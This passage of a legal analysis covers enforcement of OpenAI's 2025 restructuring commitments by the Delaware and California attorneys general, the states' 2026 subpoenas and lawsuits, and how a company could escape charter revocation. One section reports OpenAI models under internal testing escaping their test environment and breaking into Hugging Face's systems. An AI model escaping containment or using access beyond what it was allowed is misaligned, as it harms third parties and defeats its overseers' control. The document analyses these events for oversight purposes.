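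Money could influence the Foundation too, because it will receive additional shares if the PBC's shares rise at least tenfold in value within 15 years. That would make the company worth about $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. Not For Private Gain warns that this will encourage the Foundation to favor speed over caution. But the Foundation can spend those gains on its charitable work, and $130 billion already makes it one of the richest charities in the world. Whether the public got a fair price depends on the value of the right to additional shares and of the old profit caps, and OpenAI had not disclosed enough for outsiders to calculate either.

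The nonprofit did not regain all the powers it had lost. It once had the right to govern AGI, and OpenAI's earlier agreements excluded AGI from the technology that Microsoft could use. Microsoft now has some commercial rights to OpenAI's products through 2032, including products made after OpenAI achieves AGI. The Foundation can still object to a particular system on safety grounds, but it can no longer decide that AGI should not be a commercial product at all simply because that would be better for humanity.

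Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, objected that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). The review lasted more than a year, which is not especially hasty. But he is right that the agreement does not establish that OpenAI's earlier conduct was lawful, and the California memorandum expressly leaves other litigation unaffected. OpenAI answered that Musk was trying to "usurp" the states' authority, according to MLex's *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states’ authority over for-profit transition*.

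In *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025), Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, welcomed an agreement for OpenAI "to stay a nonprofit" with "critical safety guardrails". Only the Foundation is a nonprofit, and the company that makes ChatGPT is a business whose investors expect a return. Not For Private Gain was more careful, calling the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but a substantial improvement on the original plan. It considered the committee's approval rights over safety decisions the most important change.

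Weissman's objection concerns how the nonprofit will use its powers, which the text of an agreement cannot settle. If the committee never halts a release, the reason may be that OpenAI's models were safe, or that the committee was too timid or too busy to object. Part-time directors cannot examine frontier models without staff and outside experts. Not For Private Gain therefore asks the attorneys general to make the committee record in writing, at the time, how it reached each important release decision. Jennings could use those records to check whether the committee's members had considered only the mission, as OpenAI promised they would.

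## Holding OpenAI to its commitments

Jennings obtained OpenAI's commitments without filing a lawsuit, so no judge has ordered the company to keep them. A company that breaks a consent judgment risks punishment for contempt, but if OpenAI breaks one of its 2025 commitments, a state has to file a lawsuit and show that the commitment is legally binding. Some commitments are in a corporate charter or a private contract, and others appear only in the two states' documents.

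### Can the states sue on their own documents?

California can probably hold OpenAI to its commitments. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI is a written agreement that ends only if both sides consent in writing. Both sides also accepted the authority of the Superior Court in San Francisco over disputes.

The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach and does not provide for an outside monitor. California would most likely ask the judge to order OpenAI to do what it promised. Damages would be awkward because the nonprofit signed the memorandum, and taking its money would hurt the charity the Attorney General is trying to protect.

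OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, is not a named party to the memorandum, although many of the promises describe what it will do. California could argue that the memorandum binds the nonprofit's subsidiaries too. A safer course would be to sue the Foundation and ask the judge to make it use its control over the PBC.

California can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review changes that require 21 days' notice, such as a change of control. The 21 days do not start until OpenAI has handed over all the material facts. The memorandum provides no similar funding for checking whether the Safety and Security Committee does its job. To check that, the state has quarterly meetings with PBC staff and twice-yearly meetings with members of another Foundation committee.

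Delaware's Statement of No Objection is harder to classify. Its title suggests one official's decision, which would not be a contract. But the Delaware Governor's Office called the outcome a "settlement", and a judge might accept that OpenAI made its promises in exchange for Jennings's decision not to sue. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, a journalist's account of the deal, reports that both attorneys general relied on the conditions when they agreed not to object and reserved the right to go to court.

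Even if the Statement is not a contract, Jennings could argue that OpenAI broke a condition of her decision, so she can now challenge the restructuring. That threat has weakened with time. OpenAI raised another $122 billion in March 2026, and a judge would be very reluctant to undo a structure that so many investors have relied on. Jennings would do better to sue under charity law, which gives her authority over the Foundation whether or not the Statement is a contract. Not For Private Gain quotes her as saying, soon after the deal closed, that "we are not shy to go into the courtroom to benefit the public".

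### Where each commitment rests

The commitments in the PBC's certificate of incorporation are the most secure. They include a rule that directors consider only the mission when dealing with safety and security issues. The rule also covers everything that members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role. It relies on section 141(a) of the General Corporation Law, which lets a charter alter the usual powers and duties of a board.

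The PBC cannot remove these protections by itself. It needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell the company or its material assets, or weaken the rights of the Class N shares. It also needs approval to create most kinds of new stock that can vote for directors.

The table shows where the main commitments rest. The last two columns are inferences from general contract, corporate and charity law.

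| Commitment | Where it rests | Who could sue most directly | What they could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission on safety | PBC certificate | The Foundation, and perhaps other stockholders | An order against a decision that broke the rule |
| The Foundation appoints PBC directors | PBC certificate | The Foundation | A ruling on who the directors are |
| The Foundation approves changes to the mission and its own rights | PBC certificate | The Foundation | An order blocking the change |
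| The safety committee can halt a release | Foundation board resolution and a contract with the PBC | The Foundation | An order to hold back the model |
| The PBC gives the Foundation staff and technology free of charge | Contract with the PBC | The Foundation | An order to provide them |
| Two directors serve only on the Foundation's board | State documents | Either attorney general | An order to fill the second place |
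| Public reports, meetings and notice of changes | State documents | Either attorney general | The missing information, or a delay until OpenAI gives notice |
| Headquarters stay in California | California memorandum | California's Attorney General | An order against the move, unless the directors' duties required it |
| OpenAI will stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI | The "OpenAI Charter", a published policy | Possibly either attorney general | An order to keep publishing the policy, and perhaps to follow it |

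The Foundation has the strongest legal claim to enforce most of the important commitments, but most of its directors also run the PBC, so they would be suing themselves. An attorney general can step in through charity oversight. Not For Private Gain argues that the states can intervene if the Foundation keeps PBC directors who undermine the mission, or if its safety committee lets a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. This argument is sound in principle, since a charity's directors may neglect their duty by refusing to use a valuable right. But the state would have to prove why they refused, and a judge would leave them some freedom to decide what best serves the mission.

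A direct claim against the PBC would be harder. Jennings could argue that a company breaking its own charter is doing unauthorized business, but the safety rule limits what directors may consider and does not take away the company's power to build or release a model. Other stockholders may also face limits on suing, because Section 367 restricts suits over how directors balance profit against other interests, and no court has decided whether it also restricts suits over a duty to ignore profit.

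OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right, so outsiders do not know which decisions count as "safety and security". California is entitled to a copy and to any important amendments.

OpenAI's most explicit promise to stop developing a dangerous model has the weakest legal support. The Preparedness Framework, a policy OpenAI wrote for itself, calls for stopping development when a model reaches "critical" capabilities in areas such as hacking. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and European rules. The California law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation when a developer breaks its own framework. But according to Not For Private Gain (2026), the second policy is narrower and omits the promise to stop development.

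### OpenAI's first year under the commitments

By September 2026, OpenAI had not named a second director to serve only on the Foundation's board. The two directors it added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards, and each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer. Before the October 28 deadline, the OpenAI Foundation announced that it was appointing Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Christiano also joined the safety committee and can attend the PBC's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

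This satisfies Delaware's requirement of two separate directors, including Kolter, the committee's chair. It may not satisfy California's stricter wording, which requires a "current" director. If that means someone who was already on the board in October 2025, Christiano does not count. A judge might read the word more loosely, and a newcomer with no seat on the PBC's board is arguably more independent than a director who gives one up. If nobody else has joined or left since September, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards.

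Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the safety committee had "formally requested a delay" of models twice, and that its requests for more data had held up others. OpenAI has not disclosed which models these were or how long it held them back, and nothing public suggests that the committee has ever stopped a release permanently. The testimony is still the best evidence that the committee does more than approve what management wants. But Kolter said the company had not resisted, so nobody knows what would happen if it refused.

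OpenAI also paused some training and testing in August 2026, after deciding that its new model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. The pause proves that a leading developer can interrupt training when it wants to. But as far as the public record shows, OpenAI's management made that decision, so the pause doesn't establish whether the committee could order one.

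The Foundation may not have enough people to oversee the company. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and by September it still had no chief executive and no publicly known staff to supervise the PBC. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The committee can ask PBC employees for help under the support contract, but those employees work for the company the committee is supposed to check.

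In September, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's performance on 20 commitments. It found the company compliant on five and presumed compliance on eight more, mostly because it saw no sign of a breach. It called three potentially noncompliant:

- **The safety rule for directors.** The group thought that OpenAI's safety incidents called into question whether the PBC was putting the mission first.
- **Support for the Foundation.** It saw too few people and resources for overseeing the PBC.
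- **An independent majority on the PBC's board.** Six of the ten Foundation directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, and five of those six also sat on the PBC's board with Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as the sixth.

The group had opposed the restructuring, so OpenAI would probably dispute these ratings. The complaint about independence would be hard to win in court, because the memorandum lets the PBC's board decide whether a director's outside interests matter. The PBC's first annual report on its mission was due around the end of October and could resolve some of the open questions, but it had not appeared when the group made its assessment.

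### What a share listing would change

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork to list its shares (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). The company said it had not decided when to list. In August, its finance chief told employees that OpenAI would go public in 2027 or sooner.

A listing would not end the Foundation's control, because the Class N rights are in the PBC's certificate and the company cannot weaken them without the Foundation's consent. But selling ordinary shares might not trigger the 21-day notice to California, which covers only four kinds of change. Both attorneys general should therefore ask for the terms of the listing before investors have paid for their shares.

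A stock listing would make it much easier for stockholders to sue, as it did at Anthropic. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the smallest stake a stockholder needs to sue over the balancing duty would fall from about $17 billion to $2 million. But some new stockholders may sue because they think the company is too cautious. On safety issues, the directors could answer that the certificate forbids them to consider profit.

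Issuing new shares would also make it easier for investors to remove a PBC director against the Foundation's wishes. The Foundation's stake may already have fallen from 26% to about 22% in the March fundraising. If so, investors would need about 86% of the votes the Foundation doesn't hold, down from about 90%. A large listing would lower that percentage further.

If OpenAI sold shares to the public, people would probably learn more about how it governs itself. It would have to describe who controls it and would generally have to file its important contracts, which might include the one setting out the safety committee's powers. Investors could sue if the description was misleading, and a state investigator could compare it with what the committee did.

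### The states' response to the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Florida had already sued OpenAI on June 1 over allegedly deceptive practices, and 42 attorneys general were investigating user safety, data practices and child protection, as Stan (2026) reported that month in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*.

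On August 3, a group of 15 attorneys general wrote to Altman about the break-in. The letter, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) signed first, alleges possible breaches of state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes. The attorneys general ask the company to preserve 11 categories of records and demand that it protect whistleblowers. They also ask OpenAI to stop internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking until it can show that it runs them safely. Neither Delaware nor California signed, and the letter does not mention the 2025 commitments or charity law.

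Alabama, one of the 15, followed with a subpoena under a consumer law, its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* contains 16 requests, including one for the name of every employee who raised a concern about the safety of model testing. The subpoena could also produce evidence about the 2025 commitments, because it defines OpenAI to include the Foundation and its board members, and its requests cover all material on "oversight" of model testing, which could include the safety committee's records.

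California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a subpoena of OpenAI on October 1. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a response to a series of incidents involving the company's models. It is unclear which statute Bonta used. He may have relied on his authority over charities, which the 2025 memorandum cites, or on his general powers to investigate.

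Jennings's department then served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, as Baker (2026) reported on November 2 in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. The legal basis is again unclear. The power to subpoena in matters of public peace, safety and justice would fit, and Jennings could use the answers in a charity case, a consumer-fraud case or even a suit under section 284.

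Bonta then sued. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), published on November 17, reports that he accused the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, and a judge who finds one can order the defendant to end it. Deception claims usually rest on consumer-protection law. Neither theory requires a breach of the memorandum, and it is unclear whether Bonta also alleged one. The memorandum does not bar the suit, because both sides reserved their rights in other litigation.

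| Date in 2026 | Action | Legal basis | Invokes the 2025 commitments or charity law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 3 | Letter from 15 attorneys general | State and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy | No |
| August 19 or later | Alabama subpoena | Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act | No |
| October 1 | California subpoena | Unclear | Unclear |
| Reported November 2 | Delaware subpoena | Unclear | Unclear |
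| Reported November 17 | California lawsuit | Public nuisance and deception | Unclear |

Consumer law was the natural choice for most of these officials because every state has a consumer-protection statute, while only Delaware and California negotiated commitments with OpenAI. A consumer case also depends on what the company told the public, so the state does not have to find out what its directors were thinking.

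### Has any state tried to shut OpenAI down?

Only Delaware's Attorney General could sue to revoke OpenAI's charter, and no such suit is known. No state is known to have sought a general halt to training, although it is unclear exactly what orders Bonta wants from the California court. A nuisance case could in principle lead to limits on how OpenAI develops its models.

The August letter came closest to asking for a halt, but it covered only one type of internal test and left OpenAI free to train models and sell its products. It was also a request, so OpenAI could refuse without breaking a court order. Revocation would end the corporation permanently, while the attorneys general wanted the tests to stop only until the company could control them.

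If a company stopped the tests but kept training, it might produce a more dangerous model without knowing it, because developers use such tests to learn how well a model can hack. The 15 attorneys general could reply that when a test attacks a real company, the harm outweighs the value of the information. An order to move the tests into a more secure environment, with outside inspection, would address both concerns.

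### Could Jennings sue on the 2025 commitments?

Jennings has already linked safety to charity law. In their September 2025 letter to OpenAI about ChatGPT, she and Bonta wrote that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it. When she completed her review, the Delaware Department of Justice quoted her as describing an "ongoing duty to hold OpenAI accountable", especially on safety.

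Not For Private Gain argues that the Hugging Face incident involved the kind of decision the commitments cover. OpenAI's staff had to decide how to test a model of unknown ability, how closely to watch it, and whether to continue after earlier warning signs. On June 27, for example, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required".

Employees seem to have made these decisions, but the mission-only rule applies to the PBC's directors and the safety committee, so an engineer who keeps a test running to meet a deadline has not necessarily broken it. Jennings would need evidence that directors knew about the risk and put commercial interests first. The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, which may not cover these models because they were still under internal testing.

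A claim about poor oversight looks stronger. The committee's job includes reviewing OpenAI's safety practices during model development, so the limits on its power to halt a release would matter less. If the committee never asked about the security of the tests, or if OpenAI did not tell it about earlier failures, Jennings could argue that the Foundation's directors had neglected their duty to the mission. The directors could answer that they work part-time and cannot supervise every experiment, and that the committee acted once it learned what had happened. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the incident.

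If Jennings won, she could ask the Court of Chancery to order the Foundation to hire its own safety staff, require the committee's approval for the riskiest tests, and require the PBC to report serious incidents to the committee immediately. A judge would probably find such an order easier to grant than revocation, which would face the usual objections to ending a company over one incident. Before filing any of these claims, Jennings needs to know what the committee had learned before July and whether any member had asked OpenAI to stop the tests. Her subpoena could get those answers.

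## How a company could avoid or block the Attorney General

A company that expects Delaware's Attorney General to sue can move its incorporation to another state. It can also ask a federal court to stop the investigation, argue that federal law overrides state law, or fight for years in the hope that the office runs out of money or gives up. Leaving Delaware would be most effective against a revocation suit, because the suit depends on a Delaware charter.

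### How a company leaves

Section 266 of the Delaware Code lets a Delaware corporation convert into a corporation of another state. The board adopts a resolution, stockholders get at least 20 days' notice of a meeting, and the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares approve. The company then files a certificate of conversion and pays the fees. The section does not require the company to give a reason or notify the Attorney General. Until 2022 every stockholder had to consent, which made conversion impractical for most large companies.

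When the certificate takes effect, the company "shall cease to exist as a corporation of this State". It keeps its property, contracts and debts and does not have to wind up. Delaware law treats it as the same entity under a new charter, so customers might not notice the change.

Section 390 of the Delaware Code applies only to moves to a foreign country. It used to require a unanimous vote but now requires a majority. The law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2023) described a proposal to lower the requirement. A company can use the section to become a foreign corporation while remaining a Delaware one, but Delaware could then still revoke its Delaware charter.

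Neither section stops a company from leaving Delaware while the Attorney General is suing it. Liabilities from before the move survive, and the company must agree to accept legal papers in Delaware for claims about them. But after a move to Nevada, there would be no Delaware charter left to revoke, and the Court of Chancery cannot end a Nevada corporation. Dissolving would not work as well for the company, because a dissolved corporation continues to exist for pending lawsuits.

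| Delaware proceeding | Likely effect of a completed move to another state |
|---|---|
| Revocation suit | Nothing left to revoke |
| Injunction against unauthorized business | The Delaware charter no longer limits what the company does next |
| Consumer-fraud case | Continues, because it depends on sales and advertising and not on the charter |
| Suit over a charity's assets | The assets stay committed to their purpose, though another state may take over much of the supervision |

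If a company tries to leave Delaware, the Attorney General's best response is to ask the Court of Chancery to forbid it from filing a conversion certificate until the case ends. This order should be much easier to get than the one Young wanted in 1954, which would have stopped everything the segregationist group did, because the company could keep operating. The irreparable injury is also easy to explain, since leaving would destroy the court's power to grant what the state is asking for. However, no Delaware court seems to have ruled on such a request in a revocation suit.

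A listed company must tell its stockholders about a proposed conversion before they vote, so the Attorney General would have some warning, but a private company may give none. Section 228 of the General Corporation Law generally allows stockholders to act by written consent instead of at a meeting, so a few founders with a majority could approve a conversion and file it the same day. An Attorney General suing a private company should therefore ask for an order blocking any conversion when filing the complaint.

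Stockholders might object too. In *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025), stockholders challenged the travel company TripAdvisor's planned move to Nevada, where directors face less risk of being sued. The Delaware Supreme Court deferred to the directors' business judgment, partly because they were not trying to escape any existing or threatened lawsuit. Directors who moved a company to avoid a revocation suit could expect less deference. But the case was between stockholders and the people running the company, and it does not give the Attorney General a claim.

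A company that leaves Delaware also comes under a different attorney general. Texas, a popular destination, has its own form of quo warranto, and its Attorney General, Ken Paxton, has used it aggressively. He tried to close Annunciation House, a Catholic charity that shelters migrants in El Paso, and in May 2025 the Texas Supreme Court allowed him to proceed. An AI developer could pick a state whose officials favor it, but their successors might be less friendly.

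### Why a charity is harder to move

A majority of a company's stockholders can usually decide where it is incorporated. This is easiest for companies with a dominant owner. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) cites a finding by the proxy adviser Glass Lewis that 55% of reincorporation proposals came from companies with significant or controlling shareholders.

Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes, which would be enough to approve a conversion out of Delaware under section 266 unless the company's charter requires more. Because the company dates from 2021, any limit on mergers in its charter would also apply to conversion, unless the charter expressly provides otherwise. The board would have to propose the conversion, which gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust some influence. A company could drop its PBC status in the same step.

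A charity's directors, by contrast, hold its assets for a charitable purpose, and no owners can vote to release the assets from that purpose. If a donor gives money for cancer research in Delaware, the directors cannot spend it on something else just by reincorporating the charity in another state. Section 266 does not authorize a charitable nonstock corporation to convert if its charitable status "would thereby be lost or impaired". The sections on mergers with partnerships and LLCs contain similar limits, so a charity cannot avoid the rule by merging into a business.

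These limits don't stop a charity from leaving Delaware, and it could presumably become a California nonprofit if it kept its charitable status. Section 390 requires a charity moving abroad to mail notice to the Attorney General ten days beforehand, but section 266 has no such requirement for a move to another state. The Attorney General could still sue before the move if the directors were moving the charity to escape their duties, and could ask the court to keep the assets where they are.

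### What OpenAI promised about staying

OpenAI does not appear to have promised to remain a Delaware company. Its promises to the California Attorney General about location cover only the headquarters of the Foundation and the PBC, not where they are incorporated. The memorandum refers to the PBC's "Delaware charter" but does not forbid replacing it with another state's.

Delaware's notice requirement is more useful here because OpenAI must tell the state in advance about what the Delaware Department of Justice calls "significant changes in corporate governance". It would be hard to argue that changing the law that governs the directors is not significant. But the commitment as announced sets no minimum notice period, so OpenAI might give notice too late for Jennings to do much.

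The Foundation's control makes a sudden departure less likely, because the Foundation appoints the PBC's board, which would have to propose a conversion. A conversion that preserved the PBC's mission and the rights of the Foundation's special shares might not need the Foundation's formal approval. But the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues relies on a provision of Delaware law, so OpenAI would need to find a state where the rule was equally secure. If the Foundation's directors allowed a move that weakened the rule, Jennings could challenge their decision through her oversight of charities.

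OpenAI used the possibility of leaving in its talks with California. According to Asianet Newsable's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI spent months presenting itself as the heart of California's economy, a hint that jobs and capital could go elsewhere. Altman then told Bonta that he would neither leave the state nor sue it if Bonta blocked the restructuring. Bonta had been ready to sue but settled for commitments instead. It is unclear whether the hint changed his mind, since he got much of what he wanted.

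Some investors prefer that AI companies stay in Delaware. In Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026), Kyle Seeley of the New York State Common Retirement Fund said that avoiding Texas would address many concerns about the two companies' share offerings. Investors like him value Delaware because its law protects their access to the courts. They disliked changes that SpaceX adopted under Texas law after moving there. The investors' preference gives OpenAI a commercial reason to stay in Delaware, at least until it has sold its shares.

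### Does Delaware need the money too much?

Delaware depends unusually heavily on revenue from incorporations. The corporate franchise tax has recently raised more than $1 billion a year, roughly a fifth of the state's general revenue. Taxes and fees from LLCs and other entities bring the share to roughly between a quarter and a third. The state might therefore prefer not to alarm the companies incorporated there, and an Attorney General who revoked one large company's charter could make others worry about losing theirs.

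Several companies have already left Delaware. Elon Musk moved Tesla and SpaceX to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge canceled his Tesla pay package in a stockholder's suit. Dropbox moved to Nevada, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase moved to Texas. Mayer Brown lists likely reasons for such moves, including powerful shareholders, litigation, unfavorable rulings, franchise taxes and the liability of directors. The list does not include fear of the Attorney General, which is unsurprising because the office has rarely sued a large company.

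The legislature responded quickly by passing Senate Bill 21 in March 2025. The bill made it harder for stockholders to challenge deals with controlling owners and to obtain company records. It is evidence that the threat of companies leaving affects Delaware's law. It is weaker evidence that the threat affects the Attorney General, whom voters elect separately and who does not set the terms on which companies incorporate.

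Delaware would also lose very little revenue directly if a single company left. The state caps the annual franchise tax at $250,000 for the largest listed companies, so losing Anthropic, which is worth more than $1 trillion, would cost it about as much as employing two or three lawyers. It would take 4,000 departures of that size to lose $1 billion a year. The main risk is that other companies would follow, along with the law firms and registered agents that depend on them.

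A threat to leave Delaware is more believable than a threat to leave California, but one company's departure would harm Delaware less. Changing the state of incorporation is cheap, while moving OpenAI's offices and thousands of employees out of California would be expensive. California would lose a great deal if OpenAI did move.

There is a good argument that policing abuse protects this income. Honest companies gain little from being incorporated in the same state as money launderers, and scandals make Congress more likely to take over part of the incorporation business. Complaints about anonymous LLCs before 2018 embarrassed Delaware in this way. Investors also accept Delaware companies partly because they trust the state's courts, and letting a powerful company ignore its own charter could weaken that trust.

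That argument best explains why Delaware pursues shell companies, whose removal improves its reputation and costs it almost nothing. It is a weaker reason to expect action against a large AI developer, whose lawyers advise many other Delaware companies. The record since 2018 includes many shells and no major business. One would expect this if money discouraged the state from acting, but also if the state lacked a strong case against a major business.

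Delaware's governor, Meyer, wants OpenAI to stay. When Attorney General Jennings finished her review, his office issued a statement saying he was "proud that OpenAI will continue to call Delaware home". Jennings had just spent a year pressing OpenAI for concessions, and it did not leave. This suggests that an Attorney General can negotiate hard without driving a company away, though a suit to end the company would be a much bigger test.

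### Free speech, retaliation and due process

A company could sue the Attorney General in federal court and argue that the investigation punishes it for its speech. To win this First Amendment retaliation claim, the company would have to show that the Constitution protects what it said, that the Attorney General's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech caused the response.

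*Media Matters v. Paxton* is a useful example because it involved a state attorney general using a consumer law. In November 2023, Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, reported that advertisements on Elon Musk's social network X had appeared beside extremist posts. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced an investigation within days and demanded the group's records. A federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against the demand, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld it in May 2025. The group could challenge the demand before Paxton enforced it because the investigation was already interfering with its reporting.

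Jennings's subpoena to OpenAI looks different because it followed a break-in at another company, and investigating a break-in does not punish anyone for an opinion. A developer would have a better claim if its chief executive had campaigned against the Attorney General and a broad subpoena arrived the next week. An Attorney General can reduce the risk of such a claim by writing down the reasons for an investigation when it begins and treating the company's critics and friends alike.

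*First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Platkin* concerns how soon the target of a state attorney general's demand can get into federal court. New Jersey's Attorney General demanded records, including donors' names, from a group of faith-based pregnancy centers to find out whether it had misled people about its services. A federal appeals court held that the group had sued too early because no state court had yet ordered it to comply. The U.S. Supreme Court heard the case in December 2025. Even a complete win on that question would only get the group into federal court sooner, where it would still have to prove that the demand was unconstitutional. Anyone relying on either case should check for later rulings.

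Requests for employees' names could raise a similar problem to requests for donors' names. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, Alabama's request for the names of people who raised safety concerns covers any model test and has no date limit. Employees might not raise concerns if they expected the government to get their names, so a judge could reasonably narrow such a request. Delaware's request would be easier to defend if it asked about particular tests or let the company withhold names at first.

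Under a doctrine called *Younger* abstention, federal courts usually refuse to interfere with a state's pending civil enforcement case if it resembles a criminal prosecution. A suit to revoke a charter for abuse probably qualifies. Once the Attorney General files one, the company would normally have to raise its constitutional defenses in the Court of Chancery, unless it could show bad faith or similarly exceptional circumstances.

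The free-speech defense in that court would depend on why the state was suing. Marvel worried in 1954 that closing an organization might indirectly silence its members, and an AI developer could argue the same about its researchers. It is less settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat it as speech at an early stage of the case. A free-speech defense would not protect false statements to customers or a refusal to follow a valid testing law.

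Due process is unlikely to block a properly run revocation suit, because the company gets notice and a judge hears evidence before it loses its charter. The company could still argue that "abuse" is too vague for companies to know what to avoid. That objection would be serious in a suit over lawful but risky research, but weak if the company had committed fraud for years, since everyone knows that fraud is illegal. The company might also call revocation an excessive fine, but the state does not keep the money, and whatever remains after creditors are paid goes to the stockholders.

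### Whether federal law would get in the way

Federal law can override, or "preempt," state law. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the U.S. Department of Justice to create a task force to challenge state AI laws and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that the Constitution or an act of Congress overrides it.

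Section 284 would be hard to target because it does not mention AI and applies equally to corporations in any business. Chartering corporations is also one of the most firmly established state powers, as the U.S. Supreme Court recognized in *CTS Corp. v. Dynamics Corp. of America* (1987), which upheld an Indiana law on corporate takeovers. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that by October 2026 companies were starting to adopt a "self-regulatory safety framework" from Trump. Such a framework would not displace state law, but a developer that followed it could cite its compliance as evidence that it had not been abusing its charter.

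Congress could do more to block the Attorney General. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulated AI models, but the Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1. Even that ban exempted generally applicable laws that treated AI like comparable technology. Congress does not appear to have enacted a similar ban since. A future ban without that exemption could hinder Delaware, depending on how it defined a law that regulates AI.

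The reason for the lawsuit might then matter more than the text of section 284. If the Attorney General sought revocation because a developer had cheated its customers, the case would have little to do with AI policy. If the Attorney General asked a judge to stop all training above a certain level of computing power, the company could argue that Delaware was in effect regulating AI. A safety clause in the company's charter would help the state, because Delaware would be enforcing a limit the founders had chosen.

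The consumer-fraud law exempts practices that comply with Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rules, so new federal rules on how developers advertise safety could narrow what Delaware can challenge. An FTC investigation alone would not have that effect. Duball mentions reports that the commission was likely to expand its inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. An expanded inquiry might produce evidence that Delaware could use.

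Federal officials can also influence a case informally. In the Backpage case, prosecutors asked Delaware to delay the cancellation, and the state agreed. If a developer supplied important systems to the military, the federal government would probably ask the court to let the company keep operating, and a judge would take the request seriously.

### The office's staff and politics

A contested suit against a large AI developer would be a huge job for a department that mostly prosecutes crimes and represents state agencies. The department's lawyers would need to understand safety tests, search millions of internal messages and answer motions from several law firms. The state relied on outside advisers in the OpenAI review and would need them for longer in a contested suit. The OpenAI Foundation's promise to pay for some of California's experts would not help with a Delaware revocation suit.

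Other states can share the work of investigating a company. *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* (Tom's Hardware) reports that New York's Letitia James led the subpoena that 42 attorneys general served on OpenAI on June 12, 2026. Such a group can divide up the documents and split the cost of experts. Delaware could use evidence from the investigation, subject to any confidentiality rules, but its Attorney General would still have to bring the revocation suit alone.

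Jennings won reelection on November 3, 2026, against the Republican David Graham, according to The Green Papers' *Delaware 2026 General Election*. Attorneys general face no term limits and traditionally take the oath on the first Tuesday of January, according to Ballotpedia's *Attorney General of Delaware*. Her third term should therefore begin on January 5, 2027, and she will remain in office until January 2031 if she serves it out.

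Jennings has promised to hold OpenAI accountable but does not seem to have said when, if ever, she would try to revoke an AI developer's charter. Her record suggests she would negotiate first and issue subpoenas if something went wrong.

If the Attorney General left office early, the governor would choose a replacement. This happened in 2005, when Jane Brady became a judge and Governor Ruth Ann Minner appointed Carl Danberg to succeed her. A governor who is proud to have OpenAI in the state might choose someone less inclined to sue it, and the new Attorney General could drop a pending case. A company with enough money could therefore try to delay a case until a new Attorney General took office. A consent judgment would protect the state better than an informal promise, because it would still bind the company under the next Attorney General.
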